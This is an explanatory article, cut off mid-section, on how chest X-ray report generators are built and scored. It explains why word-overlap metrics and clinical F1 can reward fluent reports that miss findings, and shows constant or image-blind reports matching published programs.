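# Fluent language and diagnostic accuracy in automatically generated chest X-ray reports

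## How is a chest X-ray report written, and how does a program write one?

In automatic chest X-ray report generation, a program takes a chest X-ray and writes the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. A radiologist may correct the report as a draft, or it may go straight to the doctor who ordered the image. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, call chest radiography the most common imaging examination in the world. Many places have few people to read the images. Rwanda, for example, had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015, according to the review *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2026).

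### The radiologist's report

A radiologist reads the image at a workstation, along with a short note on the patient's condition and the reason for the examination, and often compares it with earlier images. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a Boston hospital where the radiologist dictates the report and speech recognition turns the words into text. Two of the report's titled sections matter for report generation. The findings section describes what is visible on the image, and the impression summarizes what it means.

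Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, print a real example, short enough to go through line by line:

| Part | The radiologist's words | In plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | "There is no focal consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax." | No patch of lung has filled up, and there is no fluid or stray air around the lungs. |
| Findings | "The cardiomediastinal silhouette is normal." | The outline of the heart and the tissue around it looks as it should. |
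| Findings | "There has been interval resolution of pulmonary vascular congestion." | An earlier image showed overfull blood vessels in the lungs, and they have cleared. |
| Impression | "No pneumonia or pulmonary vascular congestion." | The two problems in question are absent. |

The third line depends on an earlier X-ray, so a program that receives only the new image has no way to know it.

According to *The rules of actionable reporting*, the impression is the only section that busy clinicians are sure to read, especially in a long report. Liu and colleagues had their program write the findings section instead, because it follows most directly from the image.

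No line of the example names a disease that the patient has now, which is ordinary. A doctor orders an X-ray with a concern in mind, and "no pneumothorax" tells the doctor that the radiologist looked for one and did not find it. If the report left it out, the doctor could not tell whether the lung was fine or nobody had checked. In *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 77.8% of 144 clinicians wanted the radiologist to address every organ system, normal or not. The profession has never fully agreed on whether to report normal findings. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compares six sets of guidelines, of which only three recommend it. *Radiology reporting* quotes a radiologist named Friedman, who complained in 1983 that trainees who recite normal anatomy fall into a "mindless litany", often "unaccompanied by appropriate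 eye movements".

### The 14 classes

To compare the medical content of reports, researchers need a fixed list of things to look for, and they usually use one from Irvin and colleagues at Stanford. After a radiologist on the team reviewed 1,000 reports, the team chose 14 classes that were common and clinically important enough to include. Twelve are kinds of finding, and the other two are "Support Devices" and "No Finding". Software then reads a report and marks each class as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned.

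The percentages below come from *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019). Johnson, Pollard and colleagues ran two such programs over the Boston reports and counted the cases where both agreed. They labelled the impression if a report had one, and otherwise its findings section or its last part.

| Class | What it means | Reports that assert it | Reports that deny it |
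|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | The central shadow of heart, great vessels and nearby tissue is too wide | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| Lung Opacity | An area of lung that is whiter than it should be, whatever the cause | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| Lung Lesion | A nodule or mass in the lung | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Edema | Fluid in the lung tissue, often from a failing heart | 11.6% | 11.1% |
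| Consolidation | Air spaces filled with fluid, pus or cells, so that lung looks solid | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| Pneumonia | Infection of the lung | 6.9% | 10.6% |
| Atelectasis | Part of a lung has collapsed or not fully inflated | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| Pneumothorax | Air between lung and chest wall | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| Pleural Effusion | Fluid between lung and chest wall | 23.3% | 11.9% |
| Pleural Other | Other changes in the lining of the lung, such as thickening | 0.9% | 0.1% |
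| Fracture | A broken bone, old or new, often a rib | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Support Devices | Tubes, lines, drains, pacemakers | 28.8% | 1.3% |
| No Finding | No abnormality; devices are allowed | 33.0% | – |

Radiologists write that a pneumothorax is absent more than four times as often as they write that one is present. They mention atelectasis when they see it but almost never write that it is absent. It is therefore normal for a report not to mention atelectasis, but one that doesn't mention pneumothorax may just be short.

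Two of the 14 classes are unusual. Pneumonia is a diagnosis rather than an appearance, and Irvin and colleagues included it for images that suggest infection as the main explanation. "No Finding" is stricter than it sounds. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a report that consists of "Hyperinflation. No evidence of acute disease." Hyperinflation, meaning overinflated lungs, is not one of the classes, but mentioning it rules out the "No Finding" label, so the report gets no label at all. The same happened to 2,414 reports in the collection. The classes also leave out many other things that radiologists report, such as worn vertebrae or a winding aorta.

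### Three public datasets

Programs learn to write reports by training on large collections of images paired with radiologists' text. Most of the research uses three public collections in English.

MIMIC-CXR is the usual benchmark. It holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, all from 2011 to 2016. Johnson and colleagues began with everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department and then pulled in every other chest X-ray those patients had at the hospital in the same years. The set therefore mixes emergency arrivals with people who were already on the wards, and about a third of the images come from portable machines, which staff can wheel to a bed. Many of these patients are ill, and the test portion, on which researchers score their models, is sicker still. In the *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* release, Johnson and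 colleagues chose test patients so as to cover every class. As a result 89.1% of the 3,269 test examinations have a finding, against 76.5% in the training portion. (These counts presumably include devices, since a third of all reports carry the "No Finding" label.)

IU X-ray, also called Open-I after the search engine that hosts it, is far smaller than MIMIC-CXR, with 7,470 images and 3,955 reports from Indiana. Its training reports average 38 words, compared with 53 in MIMIC-CXR, according to *Generating Radiology Reports via Memory-driven Transformer* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2020). In *Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval*, Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues coded the reports by hand and marked 2,314 of the 3,955, or 59%, as abnormal. Their codes include osteoporosis and indwelling catheters, so "abnormal" does not necessarily mean the patient was acutely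 ill.

The CheXpert Plus dataset comes from Stanford Hospital. Irvin and colleagues released the images in 2019 with labels but without the reports. Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*, added 187,711 reports for 223,228 images of 64,725 patients. Only 10% of the images carry the "No Finding" label, and 52% show a support device. A drawback for report generation is that only 47,328 of the reports, about a quarter, have a findings section, though nearly all have an impression. Chambon and colleagues published no scores for existing report generators, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking*, tested 30 published report-generation methods and 25 general or medical large models on the dataset.

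### How the program writes

Nearly all of these programs have an encoder that turns the picture into numbers and a decoder that turns the numbers into words. R2Gen, which Chen and colleagues published in 2020, is a good example because later work borrowed so much from it.

The X-ray first goes through an image network already trained on everyday photographs. The network summarises the shapes and textures in each patch of the image as a vector, or list, of 2,048 numbers. A second network then adjusts each patch's vector using all the others, so the vector for the base of the left lung can also include information about how that area compares with the base of the right lung.

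Next comes the decoder. It takes the image vectors together with the words written so far and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program adds a likely word to the text and runs the decoder again on the longer text, and so on until the decoder produces a marker for the end of the report. (R2Gen keeps the three most promising partial reports at each step instead of betting on one.) If y₁, y₂, … , y_T are the words of the report, the probability of the whole is a product with one factor per word:

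p(report | image) = p(y₁ | image) × p(y₂ | y₁, image) × … × p(y_T | y₁, … , y_T₋₁, image)

In training, the program adjusts its internal numbers to make the radiologist's actual words as probable as possible. *Automatic Medical Report Generation* (Guo, Tahir and colleagues, 2024), a review of 112 papers, describes the same method for the field as a whole.

Each factor depends on both the image and the preceding words, but the formula doesn't set how much either must count. The word after "no pleural" will almost certainly be "effusion", which can be guessed without the image. After "there is", the choice between "no" and "a" can determine the whole diagnosis, yet it also contributes just one factor to the product.

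The basic plan of these programs has changed less than their parts. The program of Liu and colleagues in 2019 paired a convolutional network (CNN), then the standard tool for images, with two recurrent networks (RNNs), which process a sequence one item at a time while keeping a running summary. One RNN chose a topic for each sentence and the other wrote the sentence. R2Gen replaced the RNNs with a Transformer, a design that can draw directly on any earlier word, and added a memory for phrases that recur from patient to patient. In the 100 papers that *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024) covers, every encoder-decoder model from 2023 and 2024 uses a Transformer as its decoder, and eight works use R2Gen's own. Today's systems are mostly vision-language models, in which the decoder is a large language model already trained on vast amounts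 of text, and a small added component converts the image vectors into input it can use. Wang and colleagues list Hulu-Med, Lingshu and MedGemma 1.5 among the current medical ones. These models can do much more than write chest X-ray reports, but they still produce a report one word (or piece of a word) at a time.

### Missed and invented findings

The errors that matter most in a generated report are missed findings and invented findings. Both are identified by comparison with a reference report, which a radiologist wrote for the same image. A missed finding is an abnormality in the reference report that the generated report omits or denies. An invented finding, which much of the literature calls a hallucination, is an abnormality that the generated report asserts without support in the reference report.

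Liu and colleagues give an example of a program inventing a finding. The radiologist wrote "no pleural effusion", but the program writes "mild pleural effusion". Two of the three words match, but the program's version says that the patient has fluid around a lung.

Chen and colleagues print a sample report with five sentences of findings. Four describe clear lungs, the absence of disease, an unremarkable heart outline and a winding aorta. The other reads "Minimal right basilar subsegmental atelectasis noted", meaning that a small area at the bottom of the right lung has collapsed. If a program reproduced the first four word for word but left this one out, its report would miss the collapse and still read perfectly well. It might even read better, since the radiologist's version says the lungs are clear and then reports that part of one has collapsed.

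Both definitions use the radiologist's report as the standard rather than the image, and the two can differ. Chambon and colleagues compared labels extracted from the findings sections of 154 examinations with what two radiologists had marked on the images alone. Agreement was only 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gap comes from errors by the labelling software, but some findings that count as "invented" are probably on the image, and the radiologist who wrote the report did not mention them.

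When a radiologist dictates "no pneumothorax", the phrase is evidence about the patient because a trained person looked at the image first. Friedman worried that trainees might use the phrase without basing it on what they saw. A decoder trained on some two hundred thousand reports can produce it with no influence from the image at all, because the phrase often follows certain other phrases and is true of most patients. The grammar and vocabulary will be right either way, so well-formed text is no evidence that the program read the image correctly. Liu and colleagues warned in 2019 that techniques carried over from general language generation only guarantee reports that "look real rather than to predict right".

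## What do fluency scores and clinical F1 measure?

Researchers score a generated report against the reference report for the same image in two ways. Fluency scores count the words that the two reports share. Clinical F1 reduces each report to labels for the 14 classes and compares the labels. The two scores can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reference report | The heart is enlarged. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. |
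| Candidate A | The heart is normal. There is no left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. |
| Candidate B | Cardiomegaly. Left-sided effusion, small. |

Candidate A follows the radiologist's phrasing closely but wrongly rules out both the enlarged heart and the fluid. Candidate B is terse, but it includes both findings and places the fluid on the correct side.

### Counting shared words

BLEU is the best-known fluency score. IBM researchers devised it in 2002 to grade machine translation. It starts from n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words, and from a precision: the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A program could cheat by repeating a safe word, so BLEU clips the count, and an n-gram earns no more matches than it has occurrences in the reference. A program could also cheat by writing only the few words it is surest of, so a brevity penalty (BP)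 lowers the score of any candidate shorter than the reference. Write pₙ for the clipped precision, c for the length of the candidate and r for the length of the reference. Then:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU-1 uses single words only, while BLEU-4 combines runs of one, two, three and four words. For a whole test set, researchers normally pool the counts over all reports before dividing.

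Without punctuation and capitals, candidate A has 12 words and the reference has 13. Eleven of A's words occur in the reference, but A uses "no" twice and the radiologist used it once, so clipping leaves 10 matches. The precision is 10/12, or 0.83, the brevity penalty is 0.92, and BLEU-1 is 0.77. The two unmatched words, "normal" and the extra "no", are the ones that make the report wrong, but BLEU gives them the same weight as any other word.

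Two of candidate B's four words, "effusion" and "small", match the reference, so its precision is 0.5. The brevity penalty for such a short text is 0.11, which reduces BLEU-1 to 0.05. (Software that splits "left-sided" into two words would give 0.12.) On BLEU-4, A gets 0.43 and B gets zero, because B shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced ROUGE-L for automatic summaries. The metric uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. Lin and Och also proposed using it to grade translations. Recall is the length of this series divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the candidate. ROUGE-L combines the two. For A, the series is "the heart is there is left pleural effusion no pneumothorax", which is ten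 words long, and the score is 0.80 with equal weight on precision and recall. B has the right words in the wrong order, so its longest series is a single word and its score is 0.12. The score also depends slightly on the software, and B drops to 0.08 with the weighting that Leite and Soares (2023) give in *Evaluate Summarization*.

METEOR allows more variation in vocabulary. It pairs the words of the two texts one to one, matching words that are identical, share a stem or are dictionary synonyms. In its original form it combines precision P and recall R as 10PR / (R + 9P), which gives recall most of the weight. It then lowers the result by a fraction, 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³, where a chunk is a run of matched words that are side by side in both texts, so scattered matches can halve the score. A has ten matches in three chunks and scores 0.76, while B has two matches in two chunks and scores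 0.08. Synonym matching doesn't help B, because "cardiomegaly" is one word for something the radiologist described in a whole sentence.

CIDEr comes from image captioning and gives rare phrases more weight. The weight of an n-gram is its frequency in the report times the logarithm of (all reference reports / reference reports that contain it). The logarithm is 0.7 for a phrase that appears in half the reference reports and 6.9 for a phrase that appears in one in a thousand. CIDEr represents the generated report and the reference report as vectors of these weights, takes the cosine between them, and averages over n-grams of one to four words. The made-up case has no CIDEr score because the weights have to be calculated from a collection of reports. Many papers use a variant, CIDEr-D, whose usual software multiplies the result by ten, so a score of 0.5 is out of 10.

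CIDEr comes closest of the four to rewarding unusual findings, because it gives more weight to rare wording. "No pneumothorax" therefore counts for little and a rare diagnosis for a lot, but an unusual phrase counts as much as an unusual disease.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation*, describe scores of this kind as "reflecting fluency and linguistic overlap". The four scores measure overlap, but none tests whether a sentence is grammatical or easy to read. If the reference is written backwards, from "pneumothorax no effusion" to "heart the", it still scores a perfect 1.0 on BLEU-1 and 0.5 on METEOR. BLEU-4 falls to zero because its longer n-grams depend on word order. But it drops just as sharply when a readable sentence is phrased differently from the radiologist's, as in Candidate B, which also scores zero.

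The same thing happens with real reports. *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation* (Tanida, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents RGRG, a program that describes the chest region by region. When Tanida and colleagues put the reference reports into lower case, RGRG's BLEU-1 rose from 0.373 to 0.400 and its BLEU-4 from 0.126 to 0.135, though no sentence had become clearer or truer. On one healthy chest, RGRG added four correct statements about diseases the patient did not have. The radiologist had not mentioned those diseases, so the extra sentences lower ROUGE-L. When sentences were scored by region, METEOR was 0.202 for normal regions and 0.064 for abnormal ones. Some of that gap surely reflects mistakes, but Tanida and colleagues also observed that radiologists describe abnormal regions in more varied words, so a correct sentence about a disease may share few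 words with the reference.

### Turning a report into labels

To compute clinical F1, researchers run a label extractor on both reports. The older of the two common extractors is the CheXpert labeler, which Irvin and colleagues built from hand-written rules. They designed it for the impression section, but researchers now often run it or its successor on findings sections.

The labeler searches the text for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention by applying rules to the grammatical structure of the sentence. It applies some uncertainty rules first, then the negation rules, then more uncertainty rules, and counts a mention that fits no rule as positive. The rule for "cannot exclude" must run before the negation rules because one of them would otherwise match "exclude pneumothorax" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" and classify the mention as negative.

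Finally, the labeler merges all mentions of a class into one label. The class is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if no mention is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all its mentions are negative. A class with no mentions stays blank. "No Finding" can only be positive or blank.

Irvin and colleagues show the result for a real report from Stanford:

| Words in the report | Label |
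|---|---|
| "unremarkable cardiomediastinal silhouette" | Enlarged Cardiomediastinum: negative |
| "diffuse reticular pattern" (a net-like pattern in the lungs) | Lung Opacity: positive |
| "can be seen with an atypical infection" | Pneumonia: uncertain |
| "no focal consolidation" | Consolidation: negative |
| "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" | Pleural Effusion and Pneumothorax: negative |
| "mild degenerative changes in the lumbar spine" | none |
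| "old right rib fractures" | Fracture: positive |

The labeler made no mistake here, but its labels leave out the worn spine and don't show that the fractures are old and in the right ribs.

On 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand, the rules were good at detecting mentions of a class (F1 of 0.97 over all classes together) and negation (0.95), but worse at detecting uncertainty (0.85).

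CheXbert, the newer extractor, replaces the rules with BERT, a language model that learns from examples. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) first trained it to imitate the rules, using the CheXpert labeler's output for about 190,000 reports, and then corrected it with the 1,000 hand-labelled reports. They enlarged that small set with reworded copies, made by machine-translating each report into German and back.

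The two labelers differ on phrases that the rules were not written for. The CheXpert labeler marked "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as a fracture and "heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range" as cardiomegaly, and it left "mildly enlarged heart" blank. CheXbert labelled both heart phrases correctly. On 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, its average F1 across positive, negative and uncertain labels was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rules. Smit and colleagues took one radiologist's labels as the truth, and a second radiologist scored 0.805 against them.

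By this test, CheXbert labels reports about as well as a radiologist does. But two radiologists did not fully agree on what the same text said, even without an image to interpret. Some classes are much harder to label than others. CheXbert's F1 is 0.940 for Atelectasis and 0.928 for Pneumothorax, but 0.664 for Lung Lesion, 0.640 for "No Finding" and 0.534 for Pleural Other. All of these tests used text written by radiologists. Generated reports rely on stock phrases, so they are presumably easier to label, but neither team tested that.

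F1 needs a yes or no for each class, but the extractor marks each class as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Researchers always count positive as yes, and negative and blank as no, but they disagree about uncertain. To compare RGRG with two earlier lines of work that differed on this, Tanida and colleagues counted uncertain as yes in one score and as no in the other. The choice matters a lot for some classes. In the Stanford collection, Irvin and colleagues' labeler marked pneumonia as positive in 2.4% of examinations and as uncertain in 8.3%, so counting uncertain as yes more than quadruples the number of examinations counted as pneumonia.

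### From labels to F1

For each class in each report there are now two answers, one from the reference and one from the generated text. If both are yes, that is a true positive (TP). A yes in the generated report alone is a false positive (FP), or invented finding. A yes in the reference alone is a false negative (FN), or missed finding. ("No Finding" is the odd one out, since a false positive there means that the program called an abnormal chest normal.) Three quantities follow:

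precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Invented findings lower precision, and omitted findings lower recall. F1 is high only if both are high. A report that claimed the patient had every disease on the list would have perfect recall but very low precision.

In the made-up case, a label extractor that makes no mistakes would give these labels and leave the other ten classes blank:

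| Class | Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | positive | negative | positive |
| Pleural Effusion | positive | negative | positive |
| Pneumothorax | negative | negative | blank |
| No Finding | blank | positive | blank |

Over the abnormal classes, A has no true positives and two false negatives, so its F1 is 0. B has two true positives and no errors, so its F1 is 1. All the scores together look like this:

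| Score | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.43 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| F1 over the abnormal classes | 0 | 1 |

B's perfect score depends on the extractor. The CheXpert labeler left "mildly enlarged heart" blank. If it also left "the heart is enlarged" blank, the reference would have no cardiomegaly label, so B's correct "cardiomegaly" would count as an invented finding and its F1 would drop to 0.67.

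Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that agree, is a poor measure here because nearly all the answers are no. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, counted an average of 1.39 positive labels per report in the MIMIC-CXR test set. With 14 classes, answering no to every label would match the radiologist about 90% of the time.

RGRG's results show how badly accuracy can mislead. For Lung Lesion, its accuracy is 0.957, but its recall is 0.004, meaning that it reported about one in 250 of the lesions that radiologists described, and its F1 is 0.007. For Atelectasis (collapsed lung), its accuracy is only 0.602, yet it reported 85% of the cases and its F1 is 0.546. RGRG's accuracy is therefore higher for the finding it almost always misses than for the one it usually reports. F1 is less misleading here because it leaves out the cases where neither RGRG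 nor the radiologist reported the finding.

### Three ways to average

A test set has thousands of reports and up to 14 classes, and papers pool them into one F1 in three different ways. Suppose a program writes three reports, and only three classes matter:

| Patient | Reference asserts | Program asserts | F1 for this report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pleural Effusion | Pleural Effusion | 1 |
| 2 | Pleural Effusion | Pleural Effusion | 1 |
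| 3 | Pleural Effusion, Atelectasis, Fracture | Pleural Effusion | 0.5 |

Micro averaging pools all the decisions. There are three true positives and two false negatives, so F1 is 6/8, or 0.75. Macro averaging computes F1 for each class and takes the mean. F1 is 1 for Pleural Effusion and 0 for both Atelectasis and Fracture, so the mean is 0.33. Example-based averaging computes F1 for each report and takes the mean, which is 0.83.

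All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Micro F1 depends mostly on the common classes. Macro F1 gives a rare class such as Pleural Other the same weight as Pleural Effusion, so a program that never mentions rare findings scores low. Example-based F1 gives every patient equal weight, so the third patient's two missed findings count for less because that patient's score is averaged with those of two easy patients.

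The gaps are large in practice. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (Muñiz-De-León, Rosales-de-Golferichs and colleagues, 2025) reports a micro F1 of 0.323 and a macro F1 of 0.219 for its small model over the 14 classes. It lists 0.581 and 0.416 for MAIRA-2, a much larger model from Microsoft.

Many papers also give F1 for just five classes: Atelectasis, Cardiomegaly, Consolidation, Edema and Pleural Effusion. Irvin and colleagues chose these because they are both common and clinically significant. Programs tend to do better on them. On these five classes, the scores for the model of Muñiz-De-León and colleagues rise to a micro F1 of 0.374 and a macro F1 of 0.335. Excluding the rare classes removes most of the gap between the model's micro and macro F1.

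RGRG has a micro F1 of 0.547 over five classes, a micro F1 of 0.498 over all 14, and an example-based F1 of 0.447 over all 14. An F1 score is hard to interpret unless the paper states the classes and averaging method, and many comparisons between papers are unreliable because these differ.

### What clinical F1 leaves out

A report can do well on both fluency scores and clinical F1 and still direct a doctor to the wrong lung. In the made-up case, changing two words of the reference gives "The heart is enlarged. There is a large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." Both the side and the amount of fluid are now wrong. Clinical F1 is still 1, because the Pleural Effusion class doesn't include side or amount. BLEU-1 is 0.85, higher than candidate A's.

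Tanida and colleagues print a similar example from a real patient. The radiologist wrote that the fluid on the right had slightly increased since the last X-ray, that there might be a little on the left as well, and that both lung bases were partly collapsed. RGRG wrote that the fluid on the right had decreased, then two sentences later described the same fluid as unchanged. It did not mention the left side, and it placed the collapse only on the right. The two reports still match on Pleural Effusion and Atelectasis. When the extractor merges the mentions of fluid, the definite fluid on the right makes Pleural Effusion positive in both reports, and the possible fluid on the left is lost.

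Errors about change over time are not rare, since RGRG gets only the current image. Zhou and colleagues searched 2,461 findings sections from the MIMIC-CXR test set and found that 47.3% refer to an earlier examination with a word such as "prior" or "previous". Doctors often want to know whether a patient is getting better or worse, but none of the 14 classes records this.

The labels also don't record where a tube sits. In another of the printed reports, the radiologist measured the tip of a breathing tube at 5.5 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. RGRG generated "approximately 4 cm". Both reports get a positive label for Support Devices. A report that the tube had slipped past the carina into one lung, the mistake these X-rays are meant to catch, would get the same label.

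Clinical F1 also treats a finding that is ruled out the same as one that isn't mentioned, because negative and blank both count as no. Leaving out "No pneumothorax" therefore doesn't lower candidate B's score, even if the doctor asked about it. Excluding patients who had or might have had a pneumothorax, Nguyen and colleagues found that radiologists explicitly ruled one out in 42.7% of reports when the stated reason for the examination mentioned pneumothorax, and in 9.1% when it didn't.

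Nguyen and colleagues therefore proposed a Negative F1, which compares the denials in the two reports. In the made-up case, the reference has one denial and A has three, one of which is right, so A's Negative F1 is 0.5. B has no denials and scores 0. This is the only clinical score here on which A does better than B, and B's omission of the reference's denial is a real gap.

Every class also has equal weight within a report. Missing a pneumothorax, which can kill within hours, lowers the score as much as missing an old rib fracture. Later metrics such as RadGraph F1 and GREEN are designed to capture more of this detail.

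Findings outside the 14 classes have no effect on the score, except sometimes through "No Finding". For example, one of RGRG's reports contains the sentence "No free air below the right hemidiaphragm", but there is no class for free air. Radiologists look for free air under the diaphragm on chest X-rays because it can mean a hole in the stomach or bowel, which is a surgical emergency. A program could miss free air, or report it when there is none, without changing its F1 for any finding on the list.

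## Can a report score well without using the image?

A program can score well on fluency without using the image, and reports produced without the X-ray still outscore those of some programs that have it as input. Researchers use these image-blind reports as a baseline. If a program cannot outscore a text that is the same for every patient, its score is no evidence that it used the image.

### One report for every patient

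In *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* (2020), Pino and colleagues gave every patient in IU X-ray the same normal report and scored it as they would a program's output. Chen and colleagues published the R2Gen scores below, and *RL-ACRGNet* (2026) lists the scores for METransformer, a later program.

| Report on IU X-ray | Uses the image | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
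| One constant normal report | No | 0.165 | 0.357 |
| R2Gen | Yes | 0.165 | 0.371 |
| METransformer | Yes | 0.172 | 0.380 |

The constant report matches R2Gen on BLEU-4 and scores only slightly lower on ROUGE-L, but it is the same for every patient. Pino and colleagues also computed its AUC, the probability that a patient with a finding ranks above a patient without it. All patients tie under a constant report, and a tie counts as half, so its AUC is 0.500, the same as guessing.

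The three rows may not be strictly comparable, because small choices in preparing the text can change these scores a lot. Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, also tested fixed reports on IU X-ray, and the best they found had a BLEU-4 of 0.130, well below 0.165. They also trained Show, Attend and Tell, an image-captioning program, and got a CIDEr-D of 0.396, whereas Liu and colleagues had published 1.276 for the same design on the same collection. They could not explain the difference. The table therefore supports the conclusion that the constant report scores in the same range as the two programs, but not that it equals R2Gen.

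Babar and colleagues attribute the good scores of fixed reports to how radiologists write. Nearly every report covers the heart, lungs and bones, which are rarely all abnormal. Even a sick patient's report therefore consists largely of normal findings, which a fixed report describing a normal X-ray will match.

### Choosing the text to fit the score

Babar and colleagues built two kinds of fixed report. The first was the training report that scored highest against all the others. For the second, they took the most frequent words in the training reports, up to the average report length, and joined them using the most common word pairs. This second report is ungrammatical and meaningless.

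They compared both with programs that use the image. These are the results for the findings sections of IU X-ray, averaged over five random test sets of 250 records each:

| Text | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.333 | 0.104 | 0.150 | 0.396 |
| CDGPT2, built on the language model GPT-2 | 0.360 | 0.096 | 0.174 | 0.249 |
| Fixed training report with the best BLEU-4 | 0.422 | 0.124 | 0.169 | 0.120 |
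| Frequent words joined into a list | 0.491 | 0.105 | 0.203 | 0.288 |

The list of frequent words has the highest BLEU-1 and METEOR scores of the four, so the only unreadable text can get the highest "fluency" score. It is harder for a fixed text to get a high CIDEr-D score because the metric discounts common phrases, and Show, Attend and Tell scores higher on it than both fixed texts.

The fixed reports scored higher on abnormal cases as well as healthy ones. On the abnormal IU X-ray reports, with findings and impression together, the fixed training report had a BLEU-4 of 0.112, compared with 0.062 for Show, Attend and Tell and 0.109 for CDGPT2.

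Babar and colleagues lacked the computing power to train the programs on MIMIC-CXR, so they used the scores that Liu and colleagues had published. A fixed report scored 0.115 on BLEU-4, while the best program scored 0.104. The programs scored higher on CIDEr-D, but that comparison is weak evidence because of the unexplained gap on IU X-ray.

### Giving each patient someone else's report

A program might use the image and still score lower than a well-chosen fixed text. To test image use more directly, Babar and colleagues shuffled the reports that three programs had written for the IU X-ray test patients, so that each patient got a report based on another patient's X-ray. If the reports had contained much information specific to each patient, the scores should have dropped sharply.

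| Program | BLEU-4, own report | BLEU-4, shuffled | CIDEr-D, own report | CIDEr-D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.330 | 0.290 |
| MRA, which writes sentence by sentence | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.067 |
| CDGPT2 | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.324 | 0.221 |

Accuracy over the 14 classes also barely changed, going from 0.870 to 0.862 for Show, Attend and Tell and from 0.874 to 0.875 for MRA. The only statistically significant drop was in CDGPT2's ROUGE-L score.

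The experiment shows that most of each program's score came from wording that would have suited any patient. Babar and colleagues went a little too far in concluding that such programs tend to learn a report that does not depend on the image. Every BLEU-4 and CIDEr-D score in the table fell after shuffling, and a test set of 250 patients is small enough to miss a real but modest effect.

### Language models and random sentences

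A fixed report is an extreme case, since real programs vary their wording. Liu and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the text of reports alone, with no images, and called it Noise-RNN. It writes free text in the style of a radiologist about no patient in particular. On MIMIC-CXR they compared it with TieNet, a 2018 program that uses the image and that they rebuilt for the purpose:

| Score on MIMIC-CXR | Noise-RNN | TieNet | Noise-RNN as a share of TieNet |
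|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.272 | 0.296 | 92% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.074 | 0.095 | 78% |
| CIDEr | 0.716 | 1.004 | 71% |

Access to the image adds only 0.024 to ROUGE-L. The gap is widest on CIDEr.

Noise-RNN even scored higher than nearest neighbour, a method that does use the image. Nearest neighbour finds the training image most similar to the new one and copies its report. Its ROUGE-L was 0.244 and its BLEU-4 was 0.057, both lower than Noise-RNN's, although radiologists wrote the reports it copied.

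Lovelace and Mortazavi (2020), in *Learning to Generate Clinically Coherent Chest X-Ray Reports*, added clinical F1 to a similar comparison. On MIMIC-CXR, Show, Attend and Tell had a higher ROUGE-L than copying the nearest neighbour's report (0.310 against 0.228). But it was worse at reporting disease as measured by clinical F1, with a micro F1 of 0.282 against 0.335 and a macro F1 of 0.101 against 0.206.

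Boag, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, found the same kind of reversal with much cruder text. They compared random clinical sentences, grammatical but unrelated to the patient, with sentences from an n-gram language model, which chooses each word based on the few words before it. The random sentences scored higher on BLEU and CIDEr even though the n-gram sentences were more clinically accurate. More sophisticated models, however, did best on BLEU and CIDEr as well as on clinical correctness.

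### A normal template against current programs

These experiments date from 2019 to 2021, and programs have improved since. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) compared ten newer or well-known programs in *RadMatch* with a template that gave the same normal findings for every image. For each dataset, they used the normal findings section that was repeated word for word most often in the training data. On MIMIC-CXR, that text occurred 1,136 times among 62,101 normal reports, and they cut its last sentence.

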